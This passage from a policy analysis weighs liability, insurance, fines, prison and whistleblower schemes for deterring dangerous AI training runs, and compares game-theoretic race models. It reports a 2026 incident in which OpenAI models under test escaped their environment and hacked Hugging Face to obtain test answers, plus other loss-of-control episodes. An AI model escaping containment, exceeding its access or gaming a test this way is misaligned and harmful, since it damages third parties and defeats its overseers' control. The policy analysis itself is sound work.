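Insurance could also increase the money available to pay an award. At a 10 percent chance of a warning shot, more than $400 billion would have to be available to deter the $40 billion run, so the developer would need over $200 billion of cover on top of its own assets. Weil said in 2024 that existing policies tended to cover at most about $10 billion. A policy of that size would add only about $1 billion to the expected cost of the run.

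An insurer with a $10 billion policy would lose the full $10 billion in either a large accident or a catastrophe, so it has the same reason as the developer to concentrate on the large accident, which is more likely. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers may be unable to cover such risks at all, because the probabilities are so uncertain and the possible losses so large.

Many insurers seem to be reaching that conclusion about AI in general. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they are excluding AI risks from their policies. Generative AI fails three of the industry's nine criteria for judging whether a new risk is insurable, and has difficulty meeting five more. A commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI describes specialist start-ups that have entered the market. Its author, who works for one of them,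 leaves open whether insurers will spread good safety practices or just help their clients avoid paying.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are sceptical about relying on either liability or insurance. There is some evidence from cybersecurity that insurance can encourage precautions. When insurers became nervous about cyberattacks in the 2010s, precautions such as multi-factor authentication became standard, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. But cyberattacks are common, and insurers could learn from thousands of claims which precautions worked. They have no such claims from AI catastrophes. Compulsory insurance would not replace liability either. In comments to a California working group, Weil and Arnold (2025) warned that insurance probably will not work without liability, because a company that owes nothing for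 the harm it causes has nothing to insure.

If the law required $1 trillion of insurance for a training run and nobody sold it, the run could not lawfully go ahead. This requirement would stop the run more reliably than punitive damages, but only because it would work like a ban, or like a licence issued by insurers rather than officials. Weil concedes that compulsory insurance is partly a form of advance regulation. It would also require an inspector to check that developers were insured, because a developer that trained without a policy would otherwise face only the same threat of a lawsuit.

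### Foom liability and nuclear accidents

The economist Robin Hanson had suggested something similar called "foom liability", after a slang word for a sudden, runaway increase in an AI system's abilities. According to AXRP, the court would check for a list of features linked to AI catastrophes, such as the system improving itself, and punitive damages would rise by a fixed formula with each one it found.

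Weil notes that Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but objects that many of the items are matters of degree, that the formula weights them all equally, and that the result would only loosely match the harm a developer had risked. He is probably right, but this may matter less than it seems, because a developer that can pay only $200 billion would pay the same whatever the exact size of a multi-trillion-dollar award. With a published checklist, it would at least know in advance which accidents would be ruinous. The checklist would also encourage developers to avoid the listed items and ignore other dangers.

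In the United States, by contrast, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what nuclear plant operators would have to pay after an accident and required them to insure themselves up to the cap. The public bears the risk of any harm beyond that. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention the act only as an example of how legislatures can replace judge-made tort law, but Weil considers a suggestion to use it as a model for AI and rejects it. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so nuclear liability can focus on compensating victims. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, he says, and a cap on liability would remove the developer's reason to find out.

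The running example supports him. If the law limited the developer's liability to $10 billion, its expected liability under the punitive scheme would fall from $20 billion to $1 billion. The $5 billion safety measure would then reduce that expected liability by only $500 million. Such a limit makes sense when regulators are responsible for preventing harm, as they are at nuclear plants, and the main remaining task is to ensure that victims receive some compensation.

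### The Hugging Face breach

An accident in July 2026 fits Weil's idea of a warning shot fairly well. OpenAI (2026) was testing how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype, with their safeguards reduced for the test. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test answers.

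Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials but no evidence of tampering with its public models. The company replaced credentials, rebuilt the affected machines, brought in forensic specialists and told law enforcement. On July 21, OpenAI identified its own models as the source. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) counts about 17,600 actions by the agents and lists five customer datasets among the material they reached.

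Hugging Face's obvious claim would have been for compensation. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, lets victims recover investigation and repair costs and lost business (Alston & Bird, 2026). But Congress wrote the law for human intruders, and no person at OpenAI set out to hack Hugging Face. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) see a plausible case that OpenAI was reckless, because it deliberately disabled safeguards on a capable hacking system that had a restricted link to the outside world. They add that no court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out an intrusion. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that ordinary negligence may fit better, for much the same reasons. Hugging Face might also have had claims over copied code and data, a question Ritti (2026) raises in *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built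 around human conduct*.

None of these claims would have been large for a frontier developer. Hugging Face has published no total for its losses. *Nvidia buys Hugging Face, OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Astra* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Nvidia bought the whole company two months later for $12.9 billion. That price is a very generous upper bound on the losses, because a company that sold for that much had plainly not lost most of its value. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to help others build cyber defences and for the full record of what the agents had done. Neither request was a lawsuit, as The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* (2026) points out.

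Under Weil's formula, punitive damages would have depended almost entirely on the risk that the test would lead to a catastrophe, which nobody knows. For a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, a jury would have awarded $100 million if it put that risk at one in a million, and $10 billion if it put it at one in 10,000. Both awards would be higher if the jury also corrected for the chance that no warning shot would have occurred. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued for a low estimate on the grounds that the models were focused only on a test and had no wider goals. The plaintiff's lawyers could have replied that OpenAI had also not expected the models to break into another company.

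Current law would probably have ruled out such an award anyway. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and Delangue said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record. Recklessness would have been arguable. Courts also hesitate to award punitive damages at a high multiple of the compensation, and in Weil's clinical trial the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts have the power to drop the malice requirement but doubts they will, so he looks to legislation instead.

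The aftermath of the breach suggests a more basic weakness, which is that liability depends on the victim's willingness to sue. Delangue did not want to sue. Novak (2026) reports in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* that he told CNN Hugging Face was a tiny start-up of about 200 people that lacked the legal resources or the will. He also described OpenAI as a good partner. The prospect of billions in punitive damages might have changed his mind, or at least attracted lawyers willing to work for a share. But a private company can always choose to keep a powerful partner rather than sue.

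Victims may also never learn that they were harmed. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Two of the three had not noticed, Cohen and colleagues report. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI later admitted to other incidents, including a break-in to a non-public Australian government Medicare portal. Several possible lawsuits therefore exist largely because developers chose to investigate and disclose what they found. If each admission could bring a punitive award of $10 billion, fewer developers would do so. Van der Merwe and colleagues warned in 2024 that negligence law might discourage companies from investigating their own risks. They suggested that legislatures could require investigation, count it as evidence of care, or turn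 to strict liability. Strict liability would not solve this problem, because a developer would still pay nothing for an accident that nobody traces to it.

### Liability laws and bills

Legislatures have so far made little progress toward Weil's proposal. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made companies liable for harm caused by their AI systems, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff note that SB 53 does not focus on liability for harm and caps financial penalties at $1 million.

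The European Commission has withdrawn its AI Liability Directive, which was meant to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. Part of a 2026 Connecticut law would help some AI developers defend themselves in court. It sets up a pilot scheme in which the state can approve up to five private organisations to certify AI companies. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that certification would not protect a company completely. The essay argues for compulsory insurance instead, because companies would typically choose and pay their certifiers.

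AI legislation is moving slowly in Congress, so for now most victims would have to sue under existing law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The main dispute is still whether developers should pay for all the harm their agents cause or only for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The July breach gave supporters of strict liability a new argument, and a writer in Tech Policy Press used it to argue that courts should treat advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity, the older term for "abnormally dangerous".

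### What enforcement requires and how it fails

Liability requires the state to do very little before an accident. Officials don't have to know that a training run is taking place, understand the model or write safety rules for it. After an accident, though, a victim has to notice the harm, trace it to a developer and sue. The court then has to put a value on a catastrophe that did not happen, and the developer must still have the money when the court rules, perhaps years later.

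Each of these steps lowers the expected penalty. In the running example, the developer buys the $5 billion measure only if a warning shot is more than 50 percent likely to lead to full payment. Suppose that victims trace 70 percent of warning shots, sue over half of those and win punitive damages in half of the suits. Only 17.5 percent of warning shots then lead to full payment. The expected liability falls from $20 billion to $3.5 billion, and the developer no longer buys the measure because it would save only $1.75 billion.

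Lawmakers could make developers more likely to be held liable by requiring them to keep records and report accidents, and by letting a public agency sue when the victim will not. But they could do little about a catastrophe that happens without a smaller accident first, or before a court has ruled on one. In either case, liability fails even though no one has broken a rule, because a developer willing to risk a lawsuit is free to start the training run.

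## Fines and prison for breaking a safety rule

The state can penalize a developer for breaking a safety rule without waiting for an accident. A legislature sets a duty, such as reporting a safety incident within 15 days. A regulator or prosecutor finds that a developer has breached it and brings a case, and a court either imposes the penalty or reviews one the regulator has chosen.

A penalty deters only what the rule forbids. If the law only requires a developer to publish a safety plan, the state cannot punish a developer that has published one, no matter how dangerous its next training run is.

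### Three laws and their fines

The European Union's AI Act has the largest fines. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the current text of the fining rule, sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules on these models, refuses to hand over information, gives a misleading answer, refuses to let officials evaluate a model, or fails to fix a problem when told to. Providers of the most capable models must assess, reduce and document serious risks, so the Commission can fine them for poor safety work as well as missing paperwork.

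California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. Its fines apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They can owe up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, or not following their own safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect these fines. Lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million when they amended the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

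New York's RAISE Act punishes the same four failures. The law firm Davis Polk reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York also amended the act to cut its maximum fines by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and any later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

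Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The last column below shows how long the company would take to bring in revenue equal to each fine at that rate.

| Law | Enforceable from | Highest fine | Time for Anthropic to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2026 | 3 percent of the previous year's turnover, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days |
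| SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |

The European figure makes the fine look larger than it would be for a fast-growing developer, because the limit is 3 percent of the previous year's turnover. A year at Anthropic's current rate would bring in $68 billion, and 3 percent of that is about $2 billion. In the third quarter of 2025, though, Anthropic took in only $1.4 billion, and a full year at that rate would cap the fine at $168 million.

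None of these fines would deter the run worth $40 billion from the earlier examples. Even if punishment were certain, a fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would reach $40 billion only for a company with $1.3 trillion in revenue. Under SB 53, the developer would have to commit 40,000 separate violations to be fined that much.

The Commission has another threat that may matter more. It can restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*) or require the provider to withdraw it (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Losing every European customer could easily cost more than $2 billion. However, this threat works only on a developer that wants to sell the model in Europe, so it does little to deter one that plans to keep the model for its own research.

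### Dangerous runs that break no rule

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations only determines which developers have to publish and report, and the law does not limit training. Each large developer writes its own framework, which must explain how it handles matters such as testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting the weights and managing risks from internal use, but the law sets no level of safety that the framework has to meet. A developer could publish a weak framework, follow it, send the state its regular risk summaries and train a catastrophically dangerous model without violating the law.

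Fining developers for breaking their own safety frameworks may encourage them to write weak ones. A developer that promises to stop a training run if the model can help someone build a biological weapon gives the attorney general a specific commitment to enforce, while one that promises only to consider appropriate measures takes on almost no legal risk.

The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying over $1 billion of property. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts even if no one is injured, provided that the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and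 did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and the damage was almost certainly well below $1 billion. OpenAI could therefore argue that SB 53 didn't require it to report the incident unless its models had also deceived OpenAI itself. According to the California State Assembly, lawmakers narrowed some of the bill's categories of reportable incidents to those that cause harm. This was unfortunate, because a near miss may be the only warning before a catastrophe.

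New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions but will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours will start as soon as developers know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. New York will also forbid large developers to build or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so the requirement falls short of a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

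### The first investigations

The July break-in is the first serious test for regulators on both sides of the Atlantic. When the European Commission's new powers began, its model evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the EU AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

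The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January (cited in Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

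After opening a case, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before it can impose a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase. Draft rules would give officials five years to impose a fine, and six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. The long period makes it harder for a company to escape a fine by delaying, but it doesn't stop a training run in progress. The 100-day run in this report's first example would have begun and ended in the 137 days between OpenAI identifying its models as the intruders and December 5.

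California moved faster, opening a formal investigation in August and serving a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued OpenAI in November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. Besides penalties, the state wants an injunction, a court order that could change how OpenAI tests its models and could matter more than any fine available under SB 53.

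The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, OpenAI judged it safer to say little. The European rules make that less attractive by setting the same maximum fine for withholding information as for breaking the underlying safety rule.

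### Prison for executives and engineers

All the penalties in these three laws are civil or administrative, so nobody goes to prison for breaking them. But a ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar includes a 20-year prison sentence.

How easily a prosecutor could convict someone would depend on the state of mind the offence requires. Suppose the law limits training runs to 10^26 FLOP and a run reaches 1.2 × 10^26. If the offence requires intent, the prosecutor has to show that an executive meant the run to pass the limit, or at least knew that it would. If it requires only recklessness, it may be enough to show that an engineer warned the executive of a serious risk of passing the limit and the executive carried on without checking. A strict liability offence requires no guilty state of mind, so the prosecutor would only have to prove that the defendant ran the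 computation and that it passed the limit.

Prosecutors would still have to decide whom to charge in a large company. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) discusses the "many hands" problem, where many people contribute to a bad outcome and no one person is clearly responsible. AI agents add to the problem because an agent cannot have criminal intent and its developer may not have foreseen what it would do. Krook proposes strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. Responsibility is hard to assign for an event like the July break-in, which no person planned, but much easier to assign for an oversized training run, because somebody has to approve the budget and start the computation.

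American food and drug law can hold executives criminally liable for violations they did not know about. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, executives are guilty if they had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse, even though he had delegated the cleaning to others. The court allowed a defence for officers who were powerless to prevent the violation. Park was fined only $250, but two executives of an Iowa egg producer were later sentenced to three months in jail each over a 2010 salmonella outbreak, although the government did not claim they knew the eggs were contaminated.

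The main argument for extending the doctrine to AI is that requiring proof of intent rewards executives for staying ignorant. An executive who tells staff not to put warnings in writing is harder to convict than one who asks for regular reports. If ignorance is no defence, both have a reason to find out how large a training run is and whether it is legal.

However, a careful executive could go to prison because a subordinate miscounted. Good candidates might refuse to take charge of safety if the job made them the obvious defendant. Long sentences would also be hard to reconcile with the doctrine, which American courts have accepted mainly for minor offences with light punishments. These objections are weaker for a limit in FLOP, which an executive can check and stay well below, than for a duty to prevent unreasonable risk.

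The case for prosecuting ordinary engineers is weaker. A large run needs many of them, and the threat of prosecution could delay it by leading a few to refuse. But an engineer who works on one part of the software may not know the size of the run or whether the company has approval for it. Those who do know are the witnesses a prosecutor needs, and they will say less if their evidence could convict them. US antitrust prosecutors offer immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess. A similar offer could give each employee of an AI developer a reason to speak before a colleague does. It would make sense to prosecute engineers only if they knew they were breaking the law, and to keep the stricter standard for the few executives with the power to stop a run.

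### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

A breach is much more likely to come out when more people know about it. If 20 employees know and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. If only three know, the chance is 14 percent. Real colleagues influence each other, so 64 percent is probably too high, but an ordinary frontier training run involves far more than 20 people. Breaches will become easier to hide if AI agents take over more of the work.

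SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If employees show that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

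Contractors lost this protection when lawmakers amended the bill, according to the California Legislature. Engineers outside the safety team still have California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects people who report lawbreaking, so it may not protect an engineer who reports a dangerous but legal run. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. In Europe, the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with model providers, and separate channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on the models.

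None of these schemes pays whistleblowers for information. American securities law gives them 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when sanctions exceed $1 million. The fine for a single violation of SB 53 can't exceed that amount, so it wouldn't qualify under the same rule. Even if it did, the reward would be at most $300,000, which may not persuade an engineer to risk a valuable career and shares in the company. Ten percent of a $2 billion fine would be $200 million. Rewards that large would also attract weak claims, so the regulator would need enough technical staff to sort through them.

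### Auditors and assessors inside the companies

Outside auditors may also find breaches. Under the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors could start work before they know which standards to apply. Each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid offending it. Because the accord is voluntary, the government cannot fine a company just for ignoring it. But a company that ignored the accord while telling the public it was complying might violate SB 53's rule against misleading statements.

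Some developers have given independent evaluators access on more specific terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like that of Anthropic's employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a set scope. The table compares these arrangements with the reports that the state laws require.

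| Information | Who may publish it | Who can hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and model reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer, which must publish them | The developer can redact trade secrets and security information but must normally describe and justify the redactions |
| Incident reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State officials, as anonymised totals in yearly reports, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York | The state; the reports are exempt from public records requests |
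| METR's findings at Anthropic | METR | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Embedded assessors' findings at OpenAI | Each assessor | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work full time inside large banks, but those examiners work for a regulator that can penalise the bank. METR can publish its findings, which a prosecutor can read, but it cannot impose a fine or stop a run. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

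Assessors with good access probably greatly raise the chance of detecting a large unauthorised run, since such a run would take up much of the company's computing capacity for months. They are less likely to catch a brief loss of control that the company itself has not noticed. Johnson (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control in July only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Assessors who depend on the same monitoring could have missed it too. A developer that planned to break the law could also end their access, although that would alert regulators.

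### Whether penalties make companies hide incidents

Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $500 million in lawsuits, lost customers and delays. If the developer conceals the incident, there is a 20 percent chance that it is discovered and the developer pays the same $500 million plus a fine for concealment. Reporting is cheaper on average only if that fine is more than $2 billion. With SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery were above 99.8 percent.

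Lawmakers can also make it cheaper to report an incident. If confidentiality cut the cost of an honest report to $100 million, while exposure still cost $500 million, the $1 million fine would be just enough to make reporting the cheaper choice, because hiding the incident would cost $100.2 million on average. This is the best argument for keeping incident reports out of public records, even though it leaves researchers and rival developers with less to learn from.

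California's lawsuit may discourage other developers from admitting safety failures. The state says OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that admission is now part of the case against the company. A state that wants such admissions could promise lower penalties for prompt and complete reports, as Polinsky and Shavell suggest, and keep the heaviest penalties for companies that conceal or mislead. The lower penalties should not apply to a deliberate forbidden run, because a developer could then finish the run, report it and keep most of the gain.

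### What enforcement requires and how it fails

Enforcement depends first on a rule that describes the dangerous act. Officials then need a source inside the company or access to its records, enough expertise to understand what they find, and a penalty large enough to deter violations. Better detection can reduce the necessary penalty to an amount the developer is able to pay. In the $40 billion example, suppose officials working alone have a 10 percent chance of discovering the run, with the earlier chances of 70 percent that they bring a case and 90 percent that they win it. Under Becker's condition, the penalty must then be about $635 billion, over three times the developer's assets. If whistleblowers independently have a 30 percent chance of exposing the run and embedded assessors a 40 percent chance, the overall chance of discovery rises to 62 percent and the necessary penalty falls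 to about $102 billion. The developer could pay that, but it is still about 50 times the European maximum for a company with $68 billion in revenue.

Higher fines could close that gap, and a clear limit on training could close the gap in what the rules cover, but enforcement could still come too late. If a whistleblower reported a forbidden run in its second week, officials could open a case and demand documents. None of the three laws expressly lets them halt the run, so the developer could finish training in the meantime.

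## How competition between developers weakens penalties

Under Becker's condition, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain from breaking the rule. When a developer has rivals, that gain includes whatever it would lose to them by obeying the rule. Suppose the run worth $40 billion would also protect $60 billion of the developer's existing business, which a rival would take if it finished a similar run first. The gain is then $100 billion, and at a 0.5 probability of punishment, the necessary fine rises from just over $80 billion to just over $200 billion, which is more than the developer has.

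When two developers are racing, each may break a rule mainly because it expects the other to. Researchers have modelled such races in several ways and reached different conclusions about whether fear of a catastrophe would slow a race down.

### Tan's model

David Tan of Macquarie University gives the bleakest answer. His paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025, revised May 2026) models two players competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Tan has the United States and China in mind, but companies could face the same choice. The reasoning also applies to training if the training run itself could cause the catastrophe.

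Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other player is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

- V is the value of AGI.
- I is what the leader spends to deploy it.
- π is the probability that the system is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research.
- D is the cost of a catastrophe to each player.
- S is the follower's share of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero.

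On average, the players receive:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines because a catastrophe would harm the follower as much as the leader. Suppose AGI is worth $500 billion, deployment costs $90 billion, the system is 90 percent likely to be safe, and the winner takes everything.

| What happens | Player's average payoff if D is $10 trillion | Player's average payoff if D is $20 trillion |
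|---|---|---|
| The player deploys first | −$640 billion | −$1,640 billion |
| The rival deploys first | −$1,000 billion | −$2,000 billion |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

In Tan's model, a developer does $360 billion better by deploying first than by letting its rival do so, whatever the size of D. This is the expected prize of $450 billion minus the $90 billion cost. Both developers would be better off if nobody deployed, but neither can choose that outcome alone.

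With these figures, a player does better by leading than by following once AGI is worth more than I/π, or $100 billion. But deploying has a positive expected value for the leader only if AGI is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, or about $1.2 trillion. Between those two values, both players try to deploy first even though each expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the suicide region.

If D doubles to $20 trillion, the top of the region rises to about $2.3 trillion and the bottom stays at $100 billion. The region widens because more of the deployments that would have happened anyway are now bad bets, not because either player deploys sooner. The region can also exist when the follower receives part of the prize. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, shows that this requires D to exceed IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)). If the follower received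 10 percent of the prize in this example, D would have to exceed about $113 billion.

### A liability of 2D

A private liability makes leading less attractive without changing the payoff from following, because only the leader owes money if its system turns out to be unsafe. In the example, the leader has a 10 percent chance of having to pay, so the liability must exceed $3.6 trillion to outweigh the $360 billion advantage of leading.

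Tan sets the liability at 2D, here $20 trillion, because a catastrophe would cost each of the two players D. The leader then deploys only if AGI is worth at least $2.3 trillion, the point at which the two players together expect to gain. Tan says a liability of 2D closes the suicide region, but by his definition of the region, D would be enough. The second D accounts for the harm to the rival. Neither amount accounts for harm to anyone else, so 2D is too low if the players are companies and the victims include the public.

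Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral of 2D, but argues that smaller amounts would still help. He suggests that the leader put money in escrow before deployment and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. This penalty for breach would deter more than his equations imply, because they still multiply the payment by the chance that the system is unsafe. If forfeiture were certain, the collateral would only have to exceed $360 billion to stop the $500 billion deployment, but a developer with $200 billion in assets would still deploy even if it had to post all of them.

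### Sharing the prize

A government can also make losing less costly with a windfall clause, which commits the winner to sharing its profits from AGI. Each dollar that goes to the follower reduces the advantage of leading by two dollars, because the leader gives it up and the follower gains it. In the example, a 40 percent share for the follower eliminates the advantage. A share of about 48 percent would hold both players back until AGI is worth $2.3 trillion, as a liability of 2D would. The share needed approaches half as D grows.

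The winner pays out of a prize it has already won, so bankruptcy is less of an obstacle than it is for liability. But someone still has to force the winner to pay when it may have become very powerful, and military or political dominance is hard to divide. An equal split would also remove the incentive to go first with a safe system, since each player would rather let the other spend the $90 billion. Tan would accept some excess delay because the losses from delay are finite and recoverable.

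Kapelko objects that there is no authority above rival states to impose liability or sharing, and proposes a broker that AI laboratories would use voluntarily. The broker would help them share chips and data, charge them a fee and spend the money on safety research. According to Kapelko's analysis, the scheme would backfire if too much of that research also made AI more capable.

### Why a warning shot might not help

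Tan predicts that a warning shot would do little to slow the race. It might convince both players that D is larger than they thought, but a larger D equally lowers the payoffs from leading and from following.

It could even speed up the race. Suppose each player thinks its own system is 90 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 89 percent. With D at $10 trillion, that one-point difference makes deploying first worth an extra $100 billion. This is more than the $90 billion cost, so each player would try to deploy first even if AGI had no other value. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium, and it doubles if D doubles.

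However, developers may also learn from an accident that their systems are less safe than they thought. If both players' estimate of π fell from 0.9 to 0.45, they would wait until AGI was worth $200 billion instead of $100 billion. Tan also acknowledges that a severe warning shot could persuade governments to introduce liability or prize-sharing.

### Models in which the danger slows the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find more room for restraint. In their model for the think tank RAND, two countries choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The winner receives A and the loser B. If only one country accelerates, the other still wins with probability x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. A country's gain from accelerating is:

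(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c if its rival keeps to the baseline

(0.5 − x)(A − B) if its rival accelerates

For example, if the winner receives $500 billion, the loser receives nothing, x is 0.2 and c is $1 trillion, a country that accelerates alone loses $850 billion on average. Mutual restraint is therefore stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate gains $150 billion by doing the same. The cost c does not affect this gain, just as D drops out in Tan's model.

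The two models therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. As Tan points out, Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start a race, while the players in his model are already in one. This difference greatly affects the size of the penalty needed. In this example, a country needs no penalty to hold back if it trusts its rival, but needs an expected penalty of more than $150 billion if it distrusts its rival.

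*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. The risk of disaster grows as the more advanced company gets further ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the companies cannot sustain restraint. If it is moderate, either racing or restraint can last. If it is high, constant racing is unstable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not. The danger affects the leader's choice because pausing reduces the risk while its rival catches up, whereas in Tan's model the rival deploys immediately.

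An older model also supports reducing the rewards of winning. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a random level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the winner's precautions determine the risk of disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). The table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which the largest possible difference in skill affects speed as much as dropping every precaution.

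| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk of disaster if everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

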